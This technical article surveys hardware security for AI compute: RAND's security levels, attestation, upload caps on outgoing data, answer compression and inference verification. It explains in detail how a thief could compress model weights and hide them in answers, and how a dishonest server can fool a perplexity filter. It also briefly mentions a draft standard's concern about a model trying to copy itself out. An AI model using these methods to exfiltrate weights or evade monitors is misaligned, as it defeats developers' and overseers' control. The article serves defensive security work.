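# Hardware security mechanisms for AI compute: upload limits, security modules and on-chip controls on training and inference

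## What has to be protected and who the attacker is

Hardware security mechanisms for AI compute are circuits, devices and network equipment that limit what people can do with the computers that train and run AI models. They serve two purposes. Weight protection keeps thieves from copying a trained model. Compute governance lets someone other than a chip's owner, such as a regulator, an exporting country or the other party to a treaty, check or restrict how the owner uses the chip. Phones, bank cards and cloud servers already contain much of the basic technology, but several of the more ambitious proposals have not been built.

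Much of the interest in using chips to govern AI comes from American export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The department had no reliable way to learn who held a chip after it left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A year after imposing the restrictions, the department asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models. Interest in protecting model weights has a simpler, commercial origin, since a model that costs a great deal to make can be copied for very little.

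### Weights, training and inference

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. The file's size is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a portable drive.

A model's weights are the file a thief would want most, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research institute RAND. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights avoids that expense. He still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), but he may be able to infer it from the weights. He also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or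 pieces of words). The developer cannot undo a leak, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

The defender has one advantage, which is that weights are a single thing in a known place. At two terabytes, they are also too large for anyone to memorise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which engineers remember and can give away in a conversation.

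During training, a data centre runs thousands of accelerators on one job for weeks or months. Accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The chips divide the work and repeat the same cycle. They run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, calculate the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, pool the results over very fast links and update the weights. The system periodically saves a full copy of the weights to storage so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. The weights therefore sit in several places at once, and pieces of the calculation constantly travel between chips.

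During inference, when the finished model answers questions, the weights no longer change. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 2 TB model takes at least 25 of them. The chips compute the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. The user receives only text, at a few bytes per token. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference in size between weights and answers when it calls for a physical cap on outgoing data. In both training and inference, the numbers have to be readable inside the chip while it calculates, so Thiergart and colleagues regard the compute cores as an attractive target for physical attack.

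### Why a chip can carry a control

Many developers write restrictions into software, but anyone who has the program can delete the code that enforces them. A restriction built into a chip's circuits is much harder to remove, and an owner who wants a chip without it cannot simply copy one.

Chips are also convenient to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can exclude particular buyers from the market, and regulators can base rules on the number of arithmetic operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives a fourth, the extreme concentration of the supply chain. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made logic chips with features below 14 nanometres as of 2023.

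Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop circuits that meter computation, and four more years to get them into enough of the world's machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a training run that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 44 of the same chips in three years. A limit on quantity set at the factory could therefore lose most of its effect within the chip's working life.

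### Signatures, roots of trust, secure boot and attestation

Nearly every mechanism in this field rests on the same few techniques, all of them in daily use elsewhere.

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer signed exactly this message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Automatic border gates check passports this way. The state that issued the passport signed the data on its chip, and the gate has that state's public key, so a forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a different name. A valid signature shows who approved something and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is any good, so correctly signed firmware passes the check even if it has a bug.

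A chip's security checks all rely on the keys and code of a small circuit called the root of trust, which the device trusts without checking. The manufacturer puts the keys in during production, often by blowing microscopic fuses, so that software cannot rewrite them later. Similarly, the chip in a bank card contains a secret key that never leaves the card, and the payment terminal relies on answers computed with that key.

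Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) signed by an approved party. When the power comes on, fixed code in the root of trust verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware before starting it. That piece then verifies the next, and so on. This is why an iPhone starts only a genuine Apple operating system.

Attestation lets a remote party make the same check. The remote party sends the chip a nonce, a random number used once. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, signs the fingerprint together with the nonce, and sends back the result. The remote party verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. The nonce ensures that the chip's answer is not a replay of an old one. Many video games use the trusted platform module, a small security chip in the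 player's computer, in a similar way to defend against cheating.

Data centres already have this equipment. According to Ansari, the H100 has secure boot, keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture, and attestation reports that a protected part of the server's main processor verifies. Intel, AMD and Arm offer attestation for whole virtual machines. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that the signed measurement in such an attestation can cover the model weights as well as the software around them.

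*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that attestation can show that a particular model used a particular amount of computation, but not whether the result was harmful. This matters for governance because hardware can enforce only rules expressed in something a chip can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time.

### The owner as defender and the owner as attacker

Suppose a chip has all of this and every part works as designed. Whether it is secure still depends on who owns it.

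When the goal is to protect model weights, the chips' owner is the defender. An AI company with a data center of H100s wants the security checks to succeed, so it installs updates, posts guards and logs visitors. An outside thief has to get past all of these measures before he can touch a chip. An insider starts with more access, but he is surrounded by colleagues and cameras. The chip's security circuit is one layer among several, and it may only have to hold until somebody notices the attack.

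In compute governance, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who can work on it undisturbed. The owner decides whether the chip ever connects to a network or receives an update, and can destroy some chips to learn how to break into others. A data centre's physical security can also protect the attacker. CNAS describes the case of a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

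The same circuit can therefore be good enough to protect weights but not to enforce governance. Commercial products are mostly designed on the assumption that the owner is not an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues observe that the threat models of commercial accelerators (the attacks their designers undertake to resist) exclude physical attacks entirely. In an earlier report on on-chip governance, CNAS (2024) also warned that commercial versions of the technology do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

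Defending against a more capable attacker may require new chips instead of new firmware. An earlier design put an off-switch in the firmware of existing chips. Chipmakers could deploy it soon, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single point might defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), by the same researchers, therefore proposes thousands of separate security blocks in future chips, each of which would check for permission independently. The guard mechanism in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) would have to resist tampering by even stronger attackers, namely states, and its design would have to be fully open source so that rival governments could all trust it.

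Preventing theft and enforcing regulation can involve the same kind of attacker, and sometimes the same mechanism. A developer who rents chips from a cloud company, or installs a model on a customer's premises, has put the weights on hardware that somebody else holds, and the people running that hardware could steal them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip function which limits how many accelerators can connect could enforce a rule on cluster size and, during training, help to keep outsiders from the weights. Who can get physical possession of the chip, and for how long, matters more for judging a mechanism than whether it is meant to prevent theft or enforce regulation.

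### RAND's five security levels

Security against weight theft is commonly rated on a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Experts then scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND defines each security level (SL) by the class of attacker it should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

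| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, two independent security layers |
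| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated and encrypted execution, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, formal verification of key hardware, eight layers |

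RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The evidence for the upper levels is also weaker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are best read as informed judgement, and RAND thought the assessments might understate the threat, because the most capable attackers' operations rarely become public.

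In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to make it achievable, and says that current best practice at leading AI developers falls short of SL5. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026) for it. The draft adds an attacker missing from RAND's table, an AI model that tries to copy itself out, and treats this as a form of insider threat. It leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

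None of RAND's security levels covers an owner who attacks their own chip. For that case, CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, while Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Neither scheme has a benchmark as detailed as RAND's, so a claim that a governance mechanism is "secure" needs more scrutiny than a claim that a data centre meets SL3.

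### Which mechanisms exist

*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that weight protection is achievable on current hardware, but that full on-chip governance is not yet available for most hardware. Ansari's ratings, which are based on a review of published work rather than tests, suggest the same. On his scale, "near-term" means that only engineering remains, "requires R&D" means that no working prototype exists, and "speculative" means that nobody has a clear path to building it.

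| Mechanism | What it protects | Against whom | In products today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload limit: a hard cap on outgoing data | Weights | Outside thieves, insiders, compromised software | Required in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues |
| Inference verification: recomputing answers on a trusted machine | Weights, if someone hides them in answers | A compromised model server | Research stage |
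| Hardware security module: a device that uses keys without releasing them | Cryptographic keys | Outsiders and insiders | Yes for keys; RAND recommended developing a version for AI workloads |
| Trusted execution environment: isolated, encrypted execution | Weights and data in use | The machine's operator and other software on it | Yes, including on the H100, with physical attacks mostly out of scope |
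| Location check | Export rules | An owner who smuggles or resells chips | Near-term in software form, per Ansari |
| Operating licence: a signed, expiring permission to run | Rules on who may use a chip | An owner without authorisation | Some firms license chip features, per CNAS; a version for whole AI chips requires R&D |
| Fixed set: fast links only within a preset group of chips | Limits on cluster size | An owner who wants to train large models | Speculative, per Ansari |
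| Guarantee processor: a separate processor that applies agreed rules | Agreements on training and use | Any owner, including a state | No; requires R&D |

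## Limits on how much data can leave a data centre

An upload limit, also called an egress limit, caps how much data can leave a data centre or a protected part of it. It targets the last step of a theft over the network, when a thief who has broken into the servers and can read the model's weights has to send them out. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 2 TB of weights is as much data as about 670 million answers. If the cap leaves little room beyond the answers, sending the weights takes months or years, which gives the defenders time to notice.

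Ryan Greenblatt argued for upload caps in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He pointed out that defenders usually guard files much smaller than model weights, such as emails or source code. In the best case, a cap would hold even against a thief with complete control of the servers. It is also fairly simple to enforce, since counting bytes on a cable is much easier than keeping every intruder out of a complicated computer system.

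### Greenblatt's estimate

A company cannot set an upload limit below the traffic its customers need. How well the limit protects a model therefore depends on how much text the model sends out while someone might be stealing it, compared with the size of its weights.

Greenblatt did the sum for an imagined GPT-6. He assumed that GPT-4's weights take up 10¹² bytes (1 TB) when compressed and that each generation has ten times as many weights as the last, which gives 10¹⁴ bytes (100 TB) for GPT-6. For the traffic, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on earth:

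10⁵ tokens × 8 × 10⁹ people = 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens

8 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 0.1 bits per token = 8 × 10¹³ bits ≈ 10¹³ bytes

All those books together would be a tenth the size of the weights. He later compared the books with OpenAI's output, which Sam Altman put at about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of those words, and traffic grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would produce about 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months, a quarter as many as the books contain.

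The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token, which assumes very strong compression of the answers. At 1 bit per token the books are as large as the weights, and at 2 bytes per token, with no compression, they are sixteen times as large.

Greenblatt also gave an economic reason to expect a model's lifetime output to be similar in size to its training text. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. If a company's best model went on to write vastly more tokens than it was trained on, the company would have done better to spend more on training. He therefore expected the output to be at most 100 times the size of the training text, and perhaps smaller than it. That range is too wide to show whether an upload cap would prevent theft. At 0.1 bits per token, a model that writes as many tokens as it was trained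 on sends out 20 × 0.1 = 2 bits per weight, far less than the 16 bits a weight usually takes up. A model that writes ten times as many sends out 20 bits per weight, so the cap no longer prevents theft over the model's lifetime. Greenblatt called the ratio of output to training text the main source of uncertainty, and noted that AI companies have the figures needed to resolve it.

He thought there was about a 25% chance that a company could cheaply prevent all theft that didn't involve breaching the data centre's physical security. He thought it about 60% likely that serious work on compressing answers and restricting uploads would provide a useful line of defence, though without a strong guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and had not asked experts to review the post.

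In a later note he became somewhat less optimistic, because companies had begun releasing smaller models that do more computing per answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion weights, or 200 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. One advantage for the defender was that such models write long chains of reasoning that users do not normally need to receive.

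Estimates from 2026 are less favourable to upload limits than the GPT-6 calculation. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. An upload cap just high enough for that text would therefore let the weights out in about a day. A reader who replied to the post put both quantities at 1 to 10 TB, counting the text per data centre, which gives much the same result. Rinberg's 1 TB a day comes to about 9 × 10¹³ tokens in six months, around half Greenblatt's figure for GPT-6, so traffic has grown roughly as Greenblatt expected. But the weights are far smaller than the 100 TB he assumed. Rinberg's estimate is rough, and it covers all of OpenAI's models, including small ones that may not need this protection.

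One day is the worst case, in which the thief uses the line's whole capacity. Customers would then get no answers, and someone would presumably notice. To avoid notice, a thief has to stay within a small share of the traffic, so Greenblatt thought a cap could make theft hard even where total uploads exceed the size of the weights by a moderate factor.

### Compressing the answers

If the answers take up less space, the company can lower the cap without turning customers away. Greenblatt's method uses a second, weaker model whose theft would matter less, such as an open model or the company's previous one. Identical copies of it run on both sides of the cap. For each token of the strong model's answer, both copies calculate how probable they find every possible next token. A standard technique called arithmetic coding then gives the actual token a code whose length depends on its probability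 q:

length in bits ≈ −log₂ q

A token takes 1 bit to send if the weak model gave it a 50% chance, and about 0.1 bits if the weak model gave it a 93% chance. The copy of the weak model outside the cap decodes the message, so the user sees exactly what the strong model wrote. The company could also train the strong model to write briefly and to depart from the weak model's wording only where the answer requires it.

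Users like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, but sending each token separately would waste most of the capacity on addresses. Greenblatt suggested bundling ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into one message, using a custom network protocol. The two copies of the weak model must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, and small rounding differences between machines can garble everything after the first mismatch. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) restart the encoding at intervals so that an error spoils one block of text instead of the whole answer.

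Fabien Roger ran a small test of this method for Greenblatt's post with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. He used smaller Pythia models to compress the answers of larger ones, which always output the most probable token. The answers compressed to below 1 bit per token, and pairs of larger models did better than pairs of smaller ones. Greenblatt nevertheless thought the method was unlikely to get below 0.1 bits per token without further measures.

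Rinberg and colleagues tested compression on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Gzip, a common compression program, reduced the text to 44% of its size. Mistral-7B, a small open model, reduced it to 18%, and to 9% with add-on weights trained on the topic of the conversation. Mistral's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so an uncompressed token takes 15 bits and 9% is about 1.4 bits per token. That is fourteen times Greenblatt's optimistic figure, although the chatbots had not been trained to write text that Mistral could easily predict.

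The researchers compressed answers further by not preserving their exact wording. When they asked the strong model to rewrite its own answers as briefly as possible before compression, answers to maths and programming problems shrank to between 3% and 4% of their original size. Their most extreme method resembles the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the data centre drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions, the large model inside replies with ten bits, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to be sent, because the computers inside can also run the small model and work out what it would ask. The ten bits amount to between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer, but the method closes only 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

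In Rinberg's post, protection increases from one day to 5 days with ordinary model-based compression, 10 with the add-on weights and about 20 with rewriting. The question game would increase it to 250 days if it always worked, but it does not. Methods that work today therefore extend protection to a few weeks, which gives a security team time to respond to an alarm but does not remove the need for one.

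### How long a theft takes

The thief can use compression as well. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who has already taken over a model server and can read the weights, but has no physical access to the building. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like normal answers. The thief therefore opens many user accounts, asks ordinary questions and hides pieces of the weights in the replies. The theft takes T days:

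T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the weights.
- c is the compressed size divided by the original size, so sixteenfold compression means c = 1/16.
- E is the amount of data that each user receives per day.
- N is the number of accounts that the thief controls.
- s is the share of the output in which he can hide data.

If the defender has the same chance p of catching the thief on each day, the thief succeeds with probability

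(1 − p)ᵀ

A hard cap puts a ceiling on the whole denominator, however many accounts the thief opens and however well he hides the data.

Brown and colleagues calibrated the formula roughly to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB. They assumed that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and that the usable share is at most a tenth. The table applies the formula to those upper values.

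| What an average user receives per day | Data per user | Time to steal the full weights | Time with c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

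If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, the value the researchers chose, a thief using only text output has a 0.25% chance of getting the full weights out and an 83% chance of getting compressed weights out. The type of output matters even more than compression, since one image a day per user makes the theft about fifty times faster.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a fixed chance of detection is the model's weakest part. A thief who sends more data per day should be easier to catch, and compressing the weights uses the victim's own machines, which the defender might also notice. The formula is better for comparing defences than for predicting whether a particular theft would succeed.

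### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by a factor of two to four, but they need the compressed models to run fast. A thief does not need speed, so he can compress a model further and repair even a badly damaged copy with more training on his own computers, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, estimates that this allows sixteenfold compression.

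The main experiment in the 2026 paper used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, repaired it with 1 billion tokens of training (about 0.01% of what Qwen2 originally received) and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Its score fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A leading method designed for running compressed models scored 23.5% at the same size, no better than guessing. Random weights given the same repair also scored at the level of guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file. The paper describes the result as sixteenfold compression, but the reduction from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold.

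Other results in the paper are more favourable to the defender. The repaired model was clearly worse at predicting ordinary text: its loss (the average prediction error) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the exam score understates the damage. Qwen2-7B, a larger model, dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens. At 3 bits per weight, roughly fivefold compression, it still lost 5 points, and the method had no advantage over the existing one.

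The paper's largest figure, a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, is based on how closely the decompressed weights match the originals. The researchers lacked the computing resources to fully evaluate what the compressed Llama 3 models could do. They found that larger models matched their originals better at a given level of compression, which is a reason to worry about leading models, but nobody has shown that a model compressed a hundredfold still works. The compression factors are relative to 16 bits per weight, so if a company already stores its model at 4 bits, a thief who compresses it to 1.15 bits gains a factor of only about 3.5.

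Suppose that the weights take up 2 TB, the thief controls 1 GB of outgoing data a day, and the defender has a 1% chance of catching the thief each day.

| Compression | Data to send | Days needed | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 2,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | 125 | 28% |
| 100-fold | 20 GB | 20 | 82% |

To keep the thief's chance of success below 1%, the defender would need a daily detection chance of about 0.2% without compression, 4% with sixteenfold compression and 21% with hundredfold compression. The defender could instead lower the upload cap. Cutting the thief's 1 GB tenfold offsets most of a sixteenfold compression, which is why work on compressing answers matters so much.

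### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the model. One trains the model further so that its weights look more random and are harder to compress. The gain was between 3 and 10%, which would extend the 125 days in the example to 138 at most.

Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers. If a thief copies the weights out slowly, the pieces taken in different weeks should then not combine into a working model. Researchers found that an attacker could easily undo the change for a single layer. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down, but nobody has measured by how much.

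The researchers preferred the third, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that identifies the stolen copy. It holds 128 bits, enough to record when the copy was made and which data centre or server it came from. Adding it took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. The researchers could still read the mark without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. If a stolen model turned up, its owner could use the mark to trace the leak, close it and go to court.

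Brown and colleagues are more enthusiastic about the watermark than their narrow evidence justifies. They put it in one layer of one model and did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. The further training in their test was about 800 times shorter than the repair in their theft experiment. The owner can read the watermark only after obtaining the stolen weights. A criminal might expose the weights by selling the model, but a state that runs it in secret would not.

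### The cap in the SL5 draft standard

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a hardware-enforced limit on the data that leaves a weight enclave, an isolated zone inside a single building. Every system that directly handles the weights must be in such an enclave. A larger research network, which has no connection to the internet, surrounds the enclaves. The limit is set out in control SC-7(10), named after an entry in the US government's standard catalogue of security measures.

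An intruder who takes over a server may be able to change a limit set in its software, but cannot send data faster than the physical line can carry it. A line that carries 93 kilobits per second, less than twice the speed of an old telephone modem, passes at most 1 GB a day. The cap therefore still works if an attack goes unnoticed, and the standard treats it as the backstop in case traffic monitoring, searches for hidden data and other measures fail.

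Where the weights are not much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, the standard calls for other controls. This is less likely in the standard's main use case, a company that uses its best models mainly for its own automated AI research, which produces far less outgoing text than a public chatbot would. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a company could save upload capacity by keeping systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside carry it out.

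Training is the bigger difficulty. When several sites train one model together, they keep exchanging updates, and a full set of updates can be as large as the weights, so a cap that stops the weights from leaving also stops the updates. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted drives that someone carries between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. They speculate about a form of training in which the sites exchange updates once a day by courier. They list how low to set the bandwidth cap among their open questions.

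### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic is using a version of these limits. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its model weights. The controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to extract the weights before being detected.

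In the accompanying technical report, Anthropic described many of its other measures as established good practice but called the bandwidth controls "a more unique, experimental control". To set the limits, the company had to find out how data left its systems, which it said also improved its ability to detect attacks. It added that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the controls were a step in that direction.

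The controls were still in place in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists them first among ten notable security measures and no longer calls them preliminary. It describes them as network-level restrictions that make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". This is weaker than the SL5 draft's requirement that the cap make theft infeasible within an acceptable time even if nobody detects it. The report does not say that hardware enforces the limit, and it gives no figure for it, so outsiders cannot apply the formula above to Anthropic's cap.

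Anthropic also assumes a weaker attacker. In both years it designed its ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers, but not states that target the company specifically or employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

### What a cap leaves open

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive. Greenblatt considered it a big win to force thieves into physical attacks, which are riskier and harder to carry out from abroad. Under the SL5 draft, though, drives full of weights may routinely travel between buildings, so security also depends on the drives' encryption and couriers.

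An intruder can also run the model unmonitored on the company's own machines without stealing the weights. Greenblatt considered this considerably less bad than theft but thought it could still cause huge problems. The intruder might also use those machines to train an imitation of the model small enough to upload within the cap. That would occupy many accelerators for a long time, and Greenblatt thought it would be very hard to hide.

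Upload limits protect only large files. A password, a cryptographic key or a written description of a new training method passes through any usable cap at once. The add-on weights that adapt a public model to a company's private purposes are also small, at 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg estimated that a team of about 20 people using such a model on its own premises generates 0.7 GB of outgoing data a day. At that rate, the add-on weights could leave in 20 minutes to 8 hours. Small models are also vulnerable, though less so. A model of 100 billion weights at two bytes each would take 200 days to leave at 1 GB a day, or less than two weeks with sixteenfold compression.

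Images, speech and video are harder to accommodate because they increase the traffic the cap must allow. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the limit around the language model alone. Separate servers outside it would turn the model's text into speech or pictures, so only text would cross the boundary. This works as long as the valuable model produces text, but if one large model generates the video itself, the video has to pass through the cap and the defender loses most of the advantage in size.

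## Checking outgoing answers for hidden data

An upload limit has to let customers' answers through, so a thief who controls a model server could hide pieces of the weights in them. The defender can check the answers before or after they leave. The less room a check leaves for hidden data, the longer it takes to steal the weights without exceeding the limit.

### The perplexity filter

The first proposal was a simple filter. In 2024, Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested that a small language model read everything the servers send out and flag text that it finds improbable. The usual measure of this is perplexity. If the small model gives the tokens of an answer the probabilities q₁ to qₙ, then

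perplexity = exp(−(ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ) / n)

An answer has a perplexity of 2 if every token had a predicted probability of 50%, and 100 if every probability was 1%. Random characters are hard to predict, so strings of them score far higher than ordinary prose.

The filter does not have to be accurate. Karvonen calculated that if the company let 100 megabytes of flagged text through each day, 2 TB of weights would still take 20,000 days to leave. The company could therefore tolerate many false alarms without blocking customers.

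The filter only tests whether text looks natural, and most questions have many natural answers, so a thief who can choose freely among them can still hide data. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) showed that a dishonest server can easily pass this kind of test. They ran a degraded version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and adjusted its randomness setting until its average cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) matched that of the genuine model. A detector based on that average then did little better than chance.

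### Recomputing the answer

Inference verification is a much stricter test, which checks whether the model, run correctly, would have produced exactly this answer. Language models pick their words partly at random, but software generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can therefore work out what the answer should have been.

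Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a defence around this idea:

1. A trusted random-number generator commits the model server to a seed for each request. The server cannot choose or change it.
2. The server computes the answer. The gateway between the server and the customer logs the question, the answer, the seed and the version of the model.
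3. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random, so that the model server cannot predict which ones it will check.
4. For each token of the answer, the verification server recomputes which token the seed should have produced.
5. It scores the mismatches, and the security team investigates if the scores are too high.

The fourth step depends on how the software picks a token. Many systems use Gumbel-max sampling. The model first gives every possible next token a probability. The software then uses the seed to draw a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, this method picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.

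Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be" and only three tokens can follow.

| Token | Probability | Logarithm of the probability | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 60% | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| mild | 30% | −1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| wet | 10% | −2.30 | 0.40 | −1.90 |

With this seed, the server has to send "mild", even though "sunny" was twice as likely before the draw. If it sends "sunny" instead, the verification server records a gap of 0.21 between the winning total and the total for the token sent. If it sends "wet", the gap is 1.80. Karvonen and colleagues call this score Token-DiFR. A checker without the seed would have to accept any of the three words, and a free choice with these odds can carry about 1.3 bits of hidden data. With the seed, only one word is correct, so in theory the choice carries no hidden data.

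Checking an answer is faster than writing it. A model writes one token at a time and has to reload a lot of data from memory for each one. The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can run the question and answer through the model in a single pass to get the probabilities for every position. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, and Rinberg and colleagues put it at up to ten. This method also keeps one mismatch from affecting the rest of the check, whereas if the server wrote its own answer, a single different token could change everything after it.

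The company doesn't need to check every answer either. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99). A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB answers sends about 500 million answers, so 460 is a tiny sample. But the company may not recognise a tampered answer in the sample, because honest answers contain mismatches too.

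### Why honest servers produce mismatches

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round at every step of a long sum. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which an accelerator adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling. A model asked the same question twice can therefore produce slightly different probabilities.

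Rounding error usually doesn't change which word wins. In the example above, "mild" beat "sunny" by 0.21, far more than a typical rounding error. If it had won by 0.001, rounding could have reversed the result. Mismatches caused by rounding alone therefore occur mostly when the top words are nearly tied.

Mismatches are also fairly rare. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that a mismatch typically involved only two or three plausible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and compared the answers token by token. At about 95% of the points compared, answers that had been identical so far continued with the same token. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8%.

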